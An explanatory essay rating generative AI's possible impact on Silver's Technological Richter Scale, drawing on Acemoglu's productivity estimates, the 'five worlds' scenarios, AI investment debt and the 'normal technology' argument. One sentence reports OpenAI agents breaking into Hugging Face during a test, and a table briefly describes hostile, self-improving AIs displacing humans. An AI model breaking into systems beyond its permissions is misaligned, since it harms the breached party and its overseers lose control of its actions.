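# How large the impact of generative AI could be, from fizzle to superintelligence

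## The scale and its levels

The Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by how much they affect society. Nate Silver, an American statistician known for his election forecasts, proposed it in *On the Edge* (2024). He took the name and form from the earthquake scale that the physicist Charles Richter devised in 1935.

The scale is useful in arguments about generative AI, meaning systems that learn from large amounts of data to produce text, images, software and much else. People who agree that these systems matter can expect very different things from them. One person may expect something like the internet, which is an 8 on Silver's scale. Another may expect a change on the order of farming, a 9, and a third may expect machines to displace humans as the dominant force on the planet, a 10. If each step is a tenfold increase, as Silver intends, the third person expects an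 impact a hundred times larger than the first does.

### The ten levels

*AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Silver's description of the levels. In the lower half of the scale, a 1 is an idle thought, a 2 is an idea that someone acts on but never shares, a 3 reaches a patent or a prototype, a 4 finds a buyer, and a 5 succeeds commercially and matters within its category, as the leading brand of windscreen wipers does.

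A technology rated 6 disrupts its own field and has some effect beyond it. Silver rates Post-it notes 6.0 and the video cassette recorder 6.8 or 6.9, because the recorder disrupted home entertainment and then affected the film business too. A 7 has a measurable effect on everyday life. He rates credit cards a low 7 and social media a high 7. An 8 disrupts society broadly and is a candidate for technology of the century. His examples are cars, electricity and the internet.

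Technologies at level 9 permanently changed the course of human history. Silver thinks there are no more than about ten, including fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. He hesitates over nuclear weapons because they hardly affect daily life in a country under a superpower's protection. He includes them because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, which makes their expected effect enormous even if nobody ever uses them again.

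Level 10 is for a technology that opens a new epoch and alters the fate of the planet and its people. Silver compares it to the Holocene, roughly the last twelve thousand years, which he defines as the epoch in which humans became the dominant species and began to reshape the Earth. AI that replaced humans as the dominant species would count as a 10. So would other forms of the "technological singularity", a term popularised by the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil for the point at which machines drive change too fast for humans to understand.

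Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later used the scale in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asking experts from industry, universities and policy what level AI would reach by the end of 2040. Their examples differ from Silver's in ways that affect comparisons between answers.

| Level | Rank | Silver's examples | The panel's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes, video cassette recorder | Video cassette recorder |
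| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | A new epoch | AI taking the dominant position from humans | The rise of humans |

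The panel's version of Silver's scale removes the internet from level 8 and adds the Industrial Revolution at level 9. It also adds a deadline, so the panel had to judge AI as of the end of 2040, when it will still be fairly young. That is eighteen years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, and eighteen years later most American homes and factories still ran without electricity. A panel asked in 1900 to rate electricity's impact so far might reasonably have said 7.

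### What one step means

Silver borrows two features from seismology. Each level stands for an effect ten times as large as that of the level below, and events at each level happen about a tenth as often as those one level down.

Each whole step in earthquake magnitude means ten times the measured amplitude, which is the height of the wave on the instrument, but about 32 times the energy, according to the United States Geological Survey's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*. Michigan Tech's *How Do We Measure Earthquake Magnitude?* gives the same figures for a magnitude 5 compared with a magnitude 4. Two steps mean a hundred times the amplitude and roughly a thousand times the energy. Silver's statement that a magnitude 7 earthquake is ten times more powerful than a magnitude 6 is therefore right for amplitude but not for energy.

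"Ten times bigger" has no fixed unit on this scale, so it is safer to read the levels as an ordering with memorable landmarks than to do arithmetic on their sizes. Seismologists have instruments for comparing earthquakes once they choose what to measure, but no instrument measures social impact. One could count money, hours saved, lives lengthened or cut short, or changes in how people spend their days, and each count would give a different multiple for the same pair of inventions. For example, the impact of nuclear weapons is very small if measured in money but huge if measured in expected deaths.

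### What the rarity rule implies

The rule about frequency is easier to use, because it yields a probability. Take a hundred inventions that have all reached at least level 8. If each level is ten times rarer than the one below, ninety of the hundred stay in the 8s, nine stop in the 9s and one reaches 10. Someone who knew only that AI would be at least an 8 should then give about a 10% chance to its being at least a 9, and about 1% to its being a 10. In symbols, if the number of inventions at or above level *m* is proportional to 10^(−*m*), then

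P(at least 9, given at least 8) = 10^(−9) / 10^(−8) = 0.1,

and the same division for level 10 gives 0.01.

This is a weak starting point for AI because nobody measured the rule. Seismologists can estimate how fast frequency falls as magnitude rises from long catalogues of earthquakes. Silver has only a handful of inventions at level 9 and a single precedent at level 10, which was not an invention. The 1% comes from extending a pattern among smaller inventions to a level where there is no invention to check it against.

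His examples also don't fit a constant rate well. A "technology of the millennium" should appear about once in a thousand years, but the printing press and nuclear weapons arrived within about five hundred years of each other, and the panel's version of the scale adds the Industrial Revolution between them. Recent inventions may only seem more important now than they will in a thousand years. But if great inventions have become more frequent, an average rate over all of history is too low for the present.

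Another difficulty is that a technology's impact can keep growing, whereas an earthquake has one final magnitude and is over in minutes. AI in particular might keep climbing the scale because capable systems can help build better ones. thezvi finds it hard even to imagine AI reaching 9 and stopping there. If he is right, the chance of a 10 given a 9 is close to one, where the rule gives a tenth. On the other hand, someone who learned that better systems would cost far more than they earn might put the chance of a 9 well under 10%. The rule takes no account of either kind of evidence, because it treats AI as an invention picked at random. Experts plainly do not treat it that way. The averages in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a later survey of the same panel, imply an even chance of at least a 9 given at least an 8.

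### Disputed placements

The levels are subjective enough that people disagree about where to place even inventions whose effects they can already observe. Silver places the blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, somewhere in the 7s, and the microwave oven at 6. thezvi thought this was plainly wrong. He ran a poll that compared the blockchain with various 6s, and it lost so badly that he moved it down to a low 6 at best. Microwave ovens then lost heavily to the 7s, and electricity beat both the internet and cars, which are also at level 8. He also thought that Silver underrated credit cards, at least if debit cards count with them, and would accept either credit cards or mobile phones as an 8.

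Claude, Anthropic's AI system, estimated for him that microwave ovens had saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time. He compared this with the $2 trillion market value of all cryptocurrencies, which he considered inflated. The comparison is shaky. The microwave figure is a chatbot's estimate of the time saved over many years, while the cryptocurrency figure is a price at one moment, which depends as much on what buyers hope for later as on what the technology has done. The respondents to the blogger's poll are also not a representative sample of any group.

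Voters could tell without much trouble which of two inventions mattered more, but their votes don't show whether the gap was a tenth of a level or a whole level, which is supposed to be a factor of ten. Even when looking at the same recent past, two well-informed writers gave the blockchain ratings about a level apart. Forecasts about AI are harder still because the future is unknown.

Murphy and colleagues score their panel's other forecasts against data or later judgements by experts. But they told the panel that they would never settle on a right answer to this question, because it is "inherently subjective", and offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations.

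Placing an invention on the scale is hard partly because it is unclear what counts as one invention. "Electricity" includes generators, motors, lamps and the grid, and the Industrial Revolution includes far more. The more a label covers, the higher it ranks. The Second Thoughts blog essay *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* uses "Richter 10.0 AI" to cover a very wide range of advances: AI systems that do almost anything people can do, at least as fast and as well, including matters of judgement and taste; robots that come close to the same standard in physical work; and advances in materials and manufacturing. A forecaster who expects the same future but counts only the software might choose a lower number.

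### Capability, effect and productivity

Silver's levels measure effects. Much of the debate about AI uses words for capability instead, and the two come apart easily.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level of capability at which AI can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. Precise definitions vary. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote in the same survey gives a different test, under which the system must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could pass either test and fail the other. For example, one that outperformed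 nine in ten professionals in every occupation, but never the very best, would meet the main definition but not the footnote's.

Superintelligence is also a capability, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It does not translate directly into a level 10, which Silver defines as a change in who holds the dominant position on Earth, or some comparable break. thezvi interprets level 10 as requiring only the creation of minds smarter than humans, even if humans kept control of the future.

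In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. That corresponds to level 9 and above. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later found the term too coarse and split it into three grades. "Narrowly transformative" AI irreversibly changes one domain, "transformative" AI changes most of society, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" AI is comparable in effect to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's "transformative" is therefore their "radically transformative", and their middle grade is roughly an 8, so readers can't tell which level "transformative" refers to unless the writer defines it.

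AGI might not transform society, because regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep people from using AI for everything it can do. For that reason, when Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to their panel, they told members to consider only capabilities. Conversely, a system much less versatile than a human could transform society if it were very good at, say, scientific research.

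For effects on the economy there is at least a standard yardstick. Total factor productivity is the output that the quantities of labour and capital in use do not explain, and economists treat its growth as their usual measure of technical progress. In the simplest textbook form,

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α),

where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour, α the share of income that goes to capital, and *A* total factor productivity. Suppose that in some year output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, with a capital share of one third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in *A*: the economy got more out of the same inputs. This is the nearest thing economists have to a seismograph for technology, and it is not very near. It leaves out whatever has no price, and it would have registered almost nothing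 of the invention of nuclear weapons, which Silver ranks at 9.

### Size, and whether it is good

Nuclear weapons also show that a technology can rank high on the scale without being good. Silver charts separately how good or bad the outcome might be at each level. Of the classifications, *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, most clearly separates the size of the impact from whether it is good or bad. It describes five futures, without assigning them probabilities, and is modeled on five worlds that a fellow computer scientist, Russell Impagliazzo, described in 1995. Each of Impagliazzo's worlds follows from a different answer to open questions about what computers can solve efficiently. Only one of his worlds is real, and which one it is doesn't change, but the AI worlds can mix, and society could move from one to another.

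Their descriptions fall on Silver's scale roughly as follows.

| World | What happens | Level | For good or ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress runs out, or AI stays too costly for most jobs | 7 to low 8 | Limited both ways |
| Futurama | A revolution like earlier ones, with AI still a human tool | 8 to 9 | Largely good |
| AI-Dystopia | The same technology brings surveillance, mass job losses and a tiny rich elite | 8 to 9 | Markedly bad |
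| Singularia | AIs improve themselves and act as a benevolent new species | 10 | Utopian |
| Paperclipalypse | Self-improving AIs are hostile or indifferent to humans | 10 | Human extinction |

Futurama and AI-Dystopia span two levels because Aaronson and Barak group the industrial and information revolutions together, while the forecasting panel puts the industrial revolution at 9 and Silver puts the internet at 8. The lower boundary is also unclear, because definitions of a fizzle differ. The AI-Fizzle entry on the discussion forum LessWrong covers every future in which nobody ever creates transformative AI and AI's overall effect stays below that of the industrial or the computer revolution. For thezvi, a fizzle is a world in which AI proves "only internet big", which is an 8, the level of a technology of the century.

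In this scheme, each good world is paired with a bad one in which AI has an equally large impact. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak allow that people living in the same future might disagree about which of the two it is. A commenter named matt observed that two camps of researchers agree on nothing because one worries about which of these two worlds will come true, while the other worries about which world in the larger-impact pair will.

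The two dimensions, size of impact and value, are easy to confuse. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world in which people become cyborgs would fit, Aaronson answered that it would belong to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither. His answer assigns the same change in human bodies to different sizes of impact according to how one values it. The wording of the panel's question could cause similar confusion. Murphy and colleagues asked about AI's "net impact on human society", and a respondent who took "net" to mean benefits minus harms could give a low level to a technology that did both immense good and immense harm.

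Leaving aside whether the impact is good or bad, people choose different levels mainly because they disagree about three things. The first is whether AI systems will keep becoming more capable. If progress stopped soon, AI would probably end up at 7 or 8. The second is whether capable systems will change the economy. A 9 requires firms, hospitals and governments to work differently, and capable AI alone is not enough to change how they work. The third is whether AI research will speed itself up, with each generation of systems helping to build a better one sooner. This is how the AIs in both Singularia and Paperclipalypse surpass humans.

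## The case for a fizzle

In a fizzle, AI would be an important technology that fell short of expectations. In Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle scenario, AI replaces or improves some fraction of human jobs and raises productivity, but the 21st century does not become the century of AI. That would be a 7 or a low 8 on Silver's scale.

Generative AI could fizzle even if machines could one day match humans. This could happen if capability stops rising, reliable AI stays too expensive, governments restrict it, or investors stop funding it before it earns enough. The economist Daron Acemoglu also estimates a very small effect on productivity without assuming any sudden halt.

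### Capability could stall

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a limit, so a graph of their performance looks like a stretched S. Someone on the steep part of the curve can't tell from past progress when it will flatten. thezvi expects AI to matter far more than the internet did, but admits that AI may be near the top of such a curve. Developers might lack the techniques and training data to make their models much more intelligent. The scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves when developers add data and computing power, might stop holding. The cost of AI would then rise faster than its usefulness. In 2024 the leading companies said they saw no signs of this, but thezvi didn't think their statements proved anything.

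Progress could also stop in some kinds of work and continue in others. The abstract of Acemoglu's 2024 draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), separates tasks that are easy for AI to learn from tasks that are hard. The hard ones depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success from which a system could learn. A programmer can test whether code runs, and developers can train a model on millions of such tests. Nobody can run a similar test on whether a hospital should merge two departments. Models could therefore keep setting records in mathematics and programming and still leave most paid work roughly as it is. This argument for a fizzle is better than one that predicts a general stall, because new records don't refute it.

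### Reliability could cost too much

Aaronson and Barak suggest that the data and computing a system needs might grow so quickly with its performance and reliability that AI would not be worth using in many fields. Humans would remain more dependable for most jobs and would use less energy. They compare this with nuclear fusion, because AI worth much more than it costs to build and run might always be a couple of decades away.

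Making AI reliable enough for long jobs could take far more computing. Suppose a job has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time. It would complete the whole job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time, but that requires cutting its error rate to a tenth. If each halving of the error rate took four times the computing, this improvement would take about a hundred times as much.

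*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of computing has been falling by 22% a year. At that rate, computing becomes about twelve times cheaper in a decade, which helps a great deal but does not offset a hundredfold increase in the amount used.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that any mistake is fatal. A system can finish a long job with a mediocre success rate on each step if it detects and repairs its own errors, or if a person checks its work at a few points. The argument is most convincing where errors are hard to catch before they do harm.

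### Politics could stop it

Nuclear power once seemed to have limitless potential, but decades later most of it remains unrealised. Aaronson and Barak note that many people blame this more on politics and society than on engineering, and they ask whether political decisions could make AI fizzle too.

Efforts to slow AI development gained some ground in 2026. Public concern about AI was a central issue in the American midterm elections, according to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September it paused further training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*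 that the industry should coordinate how fast it moves, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. But President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

A two-week pause is very different from what happened to nuclear power. To produce a fizzle, restrictions would have to last for decades and bind every country able to train advanced models. Governments can block large data centres much as they blocked reactors, by refusing permits and electricity connections. But they can't easily recall a trained model, because people can copy the file. In 2024, thezvi saw little hope that humanity would simply choose not to build AI that would reach level 10, though he favoured considering a delay.

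### Investors could withdraw

Developing AI now takes more money than even the richest technology companies have on hand. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, slightly less than they planned in July. Bank of America estimates that spending by the largest data-centre builders could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to the Italian news report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026).

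Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). When they and Microsoft reported their results at the end of October, the four lost about $900 billion of market value in a day. Investors had begun to ask whether the returns would cover the cost of capital, even though demand was strong enough that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year.

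Much of that money is borrowed. In November the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, looked closely at the financing of data centres for the first time, studying the same four companies plus Broadcom, Nvidia and Oracle. The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026) reports that the seven will have about $800 billion of AI-related debt by the end of the year and about $3 trillion of other obligations. More than $1 trillion of those obligations are leases that have not yet begun. The rest are mostly guarantees of equipment's future value and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it.

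The newspaper misleadingly adds the two sums to reach its $3.8 trillion. UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* explains that the Fed did not discount the future payments, so they are not comparable with debt. The total for these payments is also a maximum, since the companies will pay some of them only if things go badly.

The danger is that many investments that look separate depend on the same few customers. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) gives the example of Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana built for Meta with roughly $27 billion of debt. By one estimate, $1.12 in cash is available for every dollar due on that debt. Meta can leave its leases every four years, but it must then cover part of the loss if the site sells for less than an agreed price. When the rating agency S&P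 lowered its outlook for Meta, it also lowered its outlook for the debt behind Hyperion and behind another data centre, in Texas.

Weaker companies are more exposed. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents out their computing power, earned about two thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, and one of its loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract backing it. Nvidia sells CoreWeave chips, owns part of the company and has agreed to buy its unsold capacity. Au argues in *The AI boom is showing signs of a bubble* that such arrangements encourage borrowing before there is enough demand to support it. In October some CoreWeave bonds yielded around 15%, which means buyers saw a serious risk of not being repaid.

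Schmedders also cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. The market changes every few months, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents to the Fed's survey considered AI a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, but the survey had only 23 respondents, so it also deserves little weight. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) that the trading firm Citadel Securities warned its clients about AI debt in October but did not predict an imminent credit crunch.

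AI may still succeed even if its investors lose their money. Wolf Richter (2026), in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, quotes a speech by the Fed governor Michael Barr, who considers a case in which AI vastly improves productivity but pays investors too little or too late. The Irish Times makes the same point about railways and the internet, which both outlived the companies that went bankrupt building them.

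The comparison is only partly reassuring for AI, because railway track lasts for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. After a crash, someone would have to pay for new chips. But the trained models and the knowledge of how to build them would remain, and computing power might be cheap for a while, so a crash would probably delay AI by some years. It could hold AI at a 7 only if there were another problem, such as if reliability cost so much that nobody wanted to finance a second attempt.

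### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity over ten years. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates cost savings in one part of the economy to total productivity. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.5% (5% × 10%). The estimate therefore needs only the share of the economy that AI affects and the average saving there. Aghion and Bunel set out these inputs as four numbers.

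1. **Tasks exposed to AI.** A task is exposed if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. Such tasks make up 19.9% of GDP.
2. **Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate.** A study of computer vision, meaning software that interprets images, found that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Since 23% of 19.9% is 4.6%, AI affects 4.6% of the economy within ten years.
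3. **Labour cost saved per task.** Acemoglu uses 27%, the average of a 40% gain in an experiment with skilled professionals and a 14% gain among customer service workers.
4. **Labour's share of the cost.** AI saves labour, which makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks. The total saving is 57% of 27%, or about 15%.

Multiplying the four gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu's April 2024 draft gave 0.71%, and he later lowered this to about 0.66%, which is what the same multiplication gives if labour's share is about 53%. An economy that would have produced $100 produces about $100.66 after a decade of AI. He thinks that even this may be too high, because the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn.

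Aghion and Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula. The table changes Acemoglu's inputs to theirs one at a time.

| Input changed | Gain over ten years | Compared with Acemoglu's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 1 |
| Exposed tasks: 60% instead of 19.9% | 2.1% | 3.0 times |
| Profitable to automate: 50% instead of 23% | 1.5% | 2.2 times |
| Labour cost saved: 40% instead of 27% | 1.0% | 1.5 times |
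| All three | 6.8% | 9.7 times |

Doubling any one input doubles the result, so exposure makes the most difference here only because economists disagree about it most. The profitable share makes almost as much difference. At 80%, the top of Aghion and Bunel's range, it would raise the gain to 2.5% by itself. The saving per task matters much less. Even if AI did all the labour in Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy for free, the gain would be only 2.6%. For a large effect, AI would have to be worth using in far more of the economy.

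### Economists with higher estimates

Aghion and Bunel's best objection is that Acemoglu keeps the profitable share fixed at 23% for ten years, which in effect assumes that AI gets no cheaper to use. By the computer vision study's estimates, the share would reach about 50% after a decade if AI's cost fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if it fell by 50% a year.

Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposure is less secure. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities workers need, while two studies of the tasks themselves found 18.5% and 19.9%. The 60% is also a share of tasks, but Aghion and Bunel treat it as a share of GDP. If one accepts their point about falling costs but keeps Acemoglu's other inputs, the gain is 1.5%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses Acemoglu's framework with newer evidence, also estimates 1.5%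 by 2035, according to a table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026).

With all three changes, Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with Acemoglu's 0.07. Their estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 depending on which studies they use. A second estimate, based on the effects of digital technology in the United States and electricity in Europe, is 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. But it assumes that AI will raise productivity about as much as those technologies did, and people who expect a fizzle deny that.

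Anthropic used a similar framework and data on how people use Claude to estimate 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). This estimate may be too high for the economy as a whole, because Anthropic sells Claude and Claude's users have presumably chosen the tasks in which it helps them most.

Other critics reject the framework. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaves out the most important ones. His formula measures savings on tasks that people already do, so it would have missed most of the value of electricity, which let factories reorganise and gave households appliances that nobody had made before. Aghion and Bunel use a formula with the same gap, but they point out that AI could also help produce new ideas, which might raise growth permanently. They also worry that a few technology companies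 already control the data and computing power that newcomers need, which could hold growth back.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions that keep raising productivity growth from those, like the light bulb, that raise it only while people are adopting them. Once the light bulb had been adopted, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster than before. If generative AI follows the same pattern, it could look very impressive in the 2030s and still end up as an ordinary 8.

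Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's, a difference of one level on Silver's scale. It is also close to the 0.8 points they attribute to the digital wave, which included the internet, an 8 on that scale. Judged by productivity alone, AI would be about an 8 by their estimate and about a 7 by Acemoglu's. The comparison is rough because the digital wave figure measures output per hour of work, which also rises when firms buy more equipment.

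### Is level 8 already assured?

thezvi thinks that a 7 is no longer possible as long as civilisation continues more or less normally. In 2024, when the best models were at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, he described the sceptics' case as a world in which "GPT-5-level" models, the next generation, would be about as good as AI ever got. Even then, he argued, AI would reach at least 8.0, and the improvements he was very confident of would take it to about 8.5. Developers would make models smaller and cut costs by at least another factor of ten. They would build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in several steps. People would gradually fit AI into the rest of their lives and work.

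He asked his Twitter followers how advanced models would have to be to matter at least as much as the internet. Only 45% agreed with him that GPT-5-level models would be enough. Their doubts are interesting because people who follow a writer on AI probably take the technology more seriously than most. But the respondents were guessing about models none of them had used.

Acemoglu's formula gives a way to test his claim. A tenfold fall in costs over a decade would be about 21% a year, just under the rate at which Aghion and Bunel expect half of exposed tasks to become profitable. With Acemoglu's other inputs, the gain is again about 1.5%, compared with about 8% over a decade if AI added 0.8 points a year, as the digital wave did. So cheaper models alone would not make AI as important as the internet within ten years. If AI could also help with 60% of tasks, the gain would be 4.6%, more than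 half of that 8%.

thezvi doesn't set a deadline, however, and Acemoglu stops at ten years. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity in factories, because their owners first had to replace the central drive shaft with a separate motor for each machine. Both men could be right if AI is a 7 in 2034 and an 8 in 2055. I would not go as far as "assured", though, because a long delay also leaves time for prices, laws or public attitudes to turn against the technology.

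### What a fizzle could still mean

AI models have passed the point where sceptics in 2024 expected capability to stall. On the capabilities index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. thezvi argued that any substantial advance beyond GPT-5-level models would take AI to at least a 9. On that view, a fizzle has already been ruled out, but it remains possible if AI's effects depend on more than capability.

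Acemoglu's forecast runs until about 2034, so newer models can't refute it by themselves, but they do make some of his inputs look dated. His 27% estimate for labour cost savings comes from experiments with tools from the first years of generative AI. His assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks will be profitable to automate is also harder to defend as models improve. The case for his result now rests mainly on the hard-to-learn tasks and the difficulty of changing how organisations work.

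AI progress could still stall tomorrow, but it would stall at a higher level than thezvi had in mind, which makes a 7 less likely and an 8 more likely. A financial crash could cause a stall by cutting off the money for larger models. A deliberate slowdown could also cause one, if the pauses of 2026 became lasting limits on training or on access to the most capable systems.

Unlike the other kinds of fizzle, a deliberate slowdown would be reversible, because people would still know how to start again. If it lasted until 2040, the experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues might see AI at 7 or 8 by their deadline. But it might not meet LessWrong's definition, under which a fizzle is permanent.

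## The case for a technology of the century

AI could keep improving for decades and still end up about as important as electricity or the internet, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, over decades and with people still in charge of it.

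Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects would come slowly even if it improved very fast, whereas people who expect a fizzle think it will stop improving or cost too much. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many readers in August 2025, they warmed to the pair's essay. The two objected in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view. The view is therefore hard to test by looking at models, and the evidence has to come from how quickly people adopt AI and how long they took to adopt earlier inventions.

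### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new idea to its effect on society into four stages: invention, application, adoption and adaptation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. Researchers invent large language models, a company builds one into a code editor, individuals begin to make simple apps with it, and eventually software itself changes, with programs tailored to each person. A different factor limits the speed of each stage.

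The pace of invention depends on how quickly researchers find and accept new ideas. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that new ideas are replacing old ones as fast. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades, and a single design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years. Johan Chu and James Evans studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on this limit, since they would expect slow effects even if research methods improved arbitrarily fast.

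Turning a method into a product takes longer where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions, and developers use data from that driving to improve the software. But because mistakes could kill people, developers could make the conditions only a little harder each round, and the process took more than twenty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from experiments on patients, companies or whole economies.

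Then people have to learn to use the product. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as evidence of slow adoption. But use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which suggests that a badly designed menu was partly responsible for the low use.

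Adaptation is usually the slowest stage, because organisations, professions and laws have to change, often together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In earlier work, the two men and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software to predict individual outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Institutions have some reason to be careful. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

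Even a willing organisation may gain little at first. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the slow parts still depend on a regulator or some other outside constraint. These slow parts are weak links that limit total output, however fast the rest becomes. Competition can also cancel the gain. If the lawyers on both sides of a case can file twice as many motions, their clients may be no better off.

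### What steam, electricity and computers did

Electric motors are the standard example of slow adaptation. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why factories kept their central drive shafts for so long. At first, owners replaced the steam engine that turned the shaft with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel and changed little else. With a separate motor for each machine, they could spread the work over a single floor, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this layout usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap one that was still in good condition.

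Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920, nearly forty years after the first power stations opened. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David attributed roughly half of this acceleration to the motors. Tractors also spread slowly. Only 4% of American farms had one by 1920, according to Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma*, although mechanised farming eventually raised American GDP by 8%.

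Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," the economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, when large companies had been using them for about thirty years. A productivity boom finally came in the mid-1990s. The economist Paul Krugman agrees that the history of electrification helped economists foresee this delay, but he adds that the computer boom ended disappointingly early and that the great boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies. A slow start therefore doesn't guarantee that a technology will eventually have a large impact.

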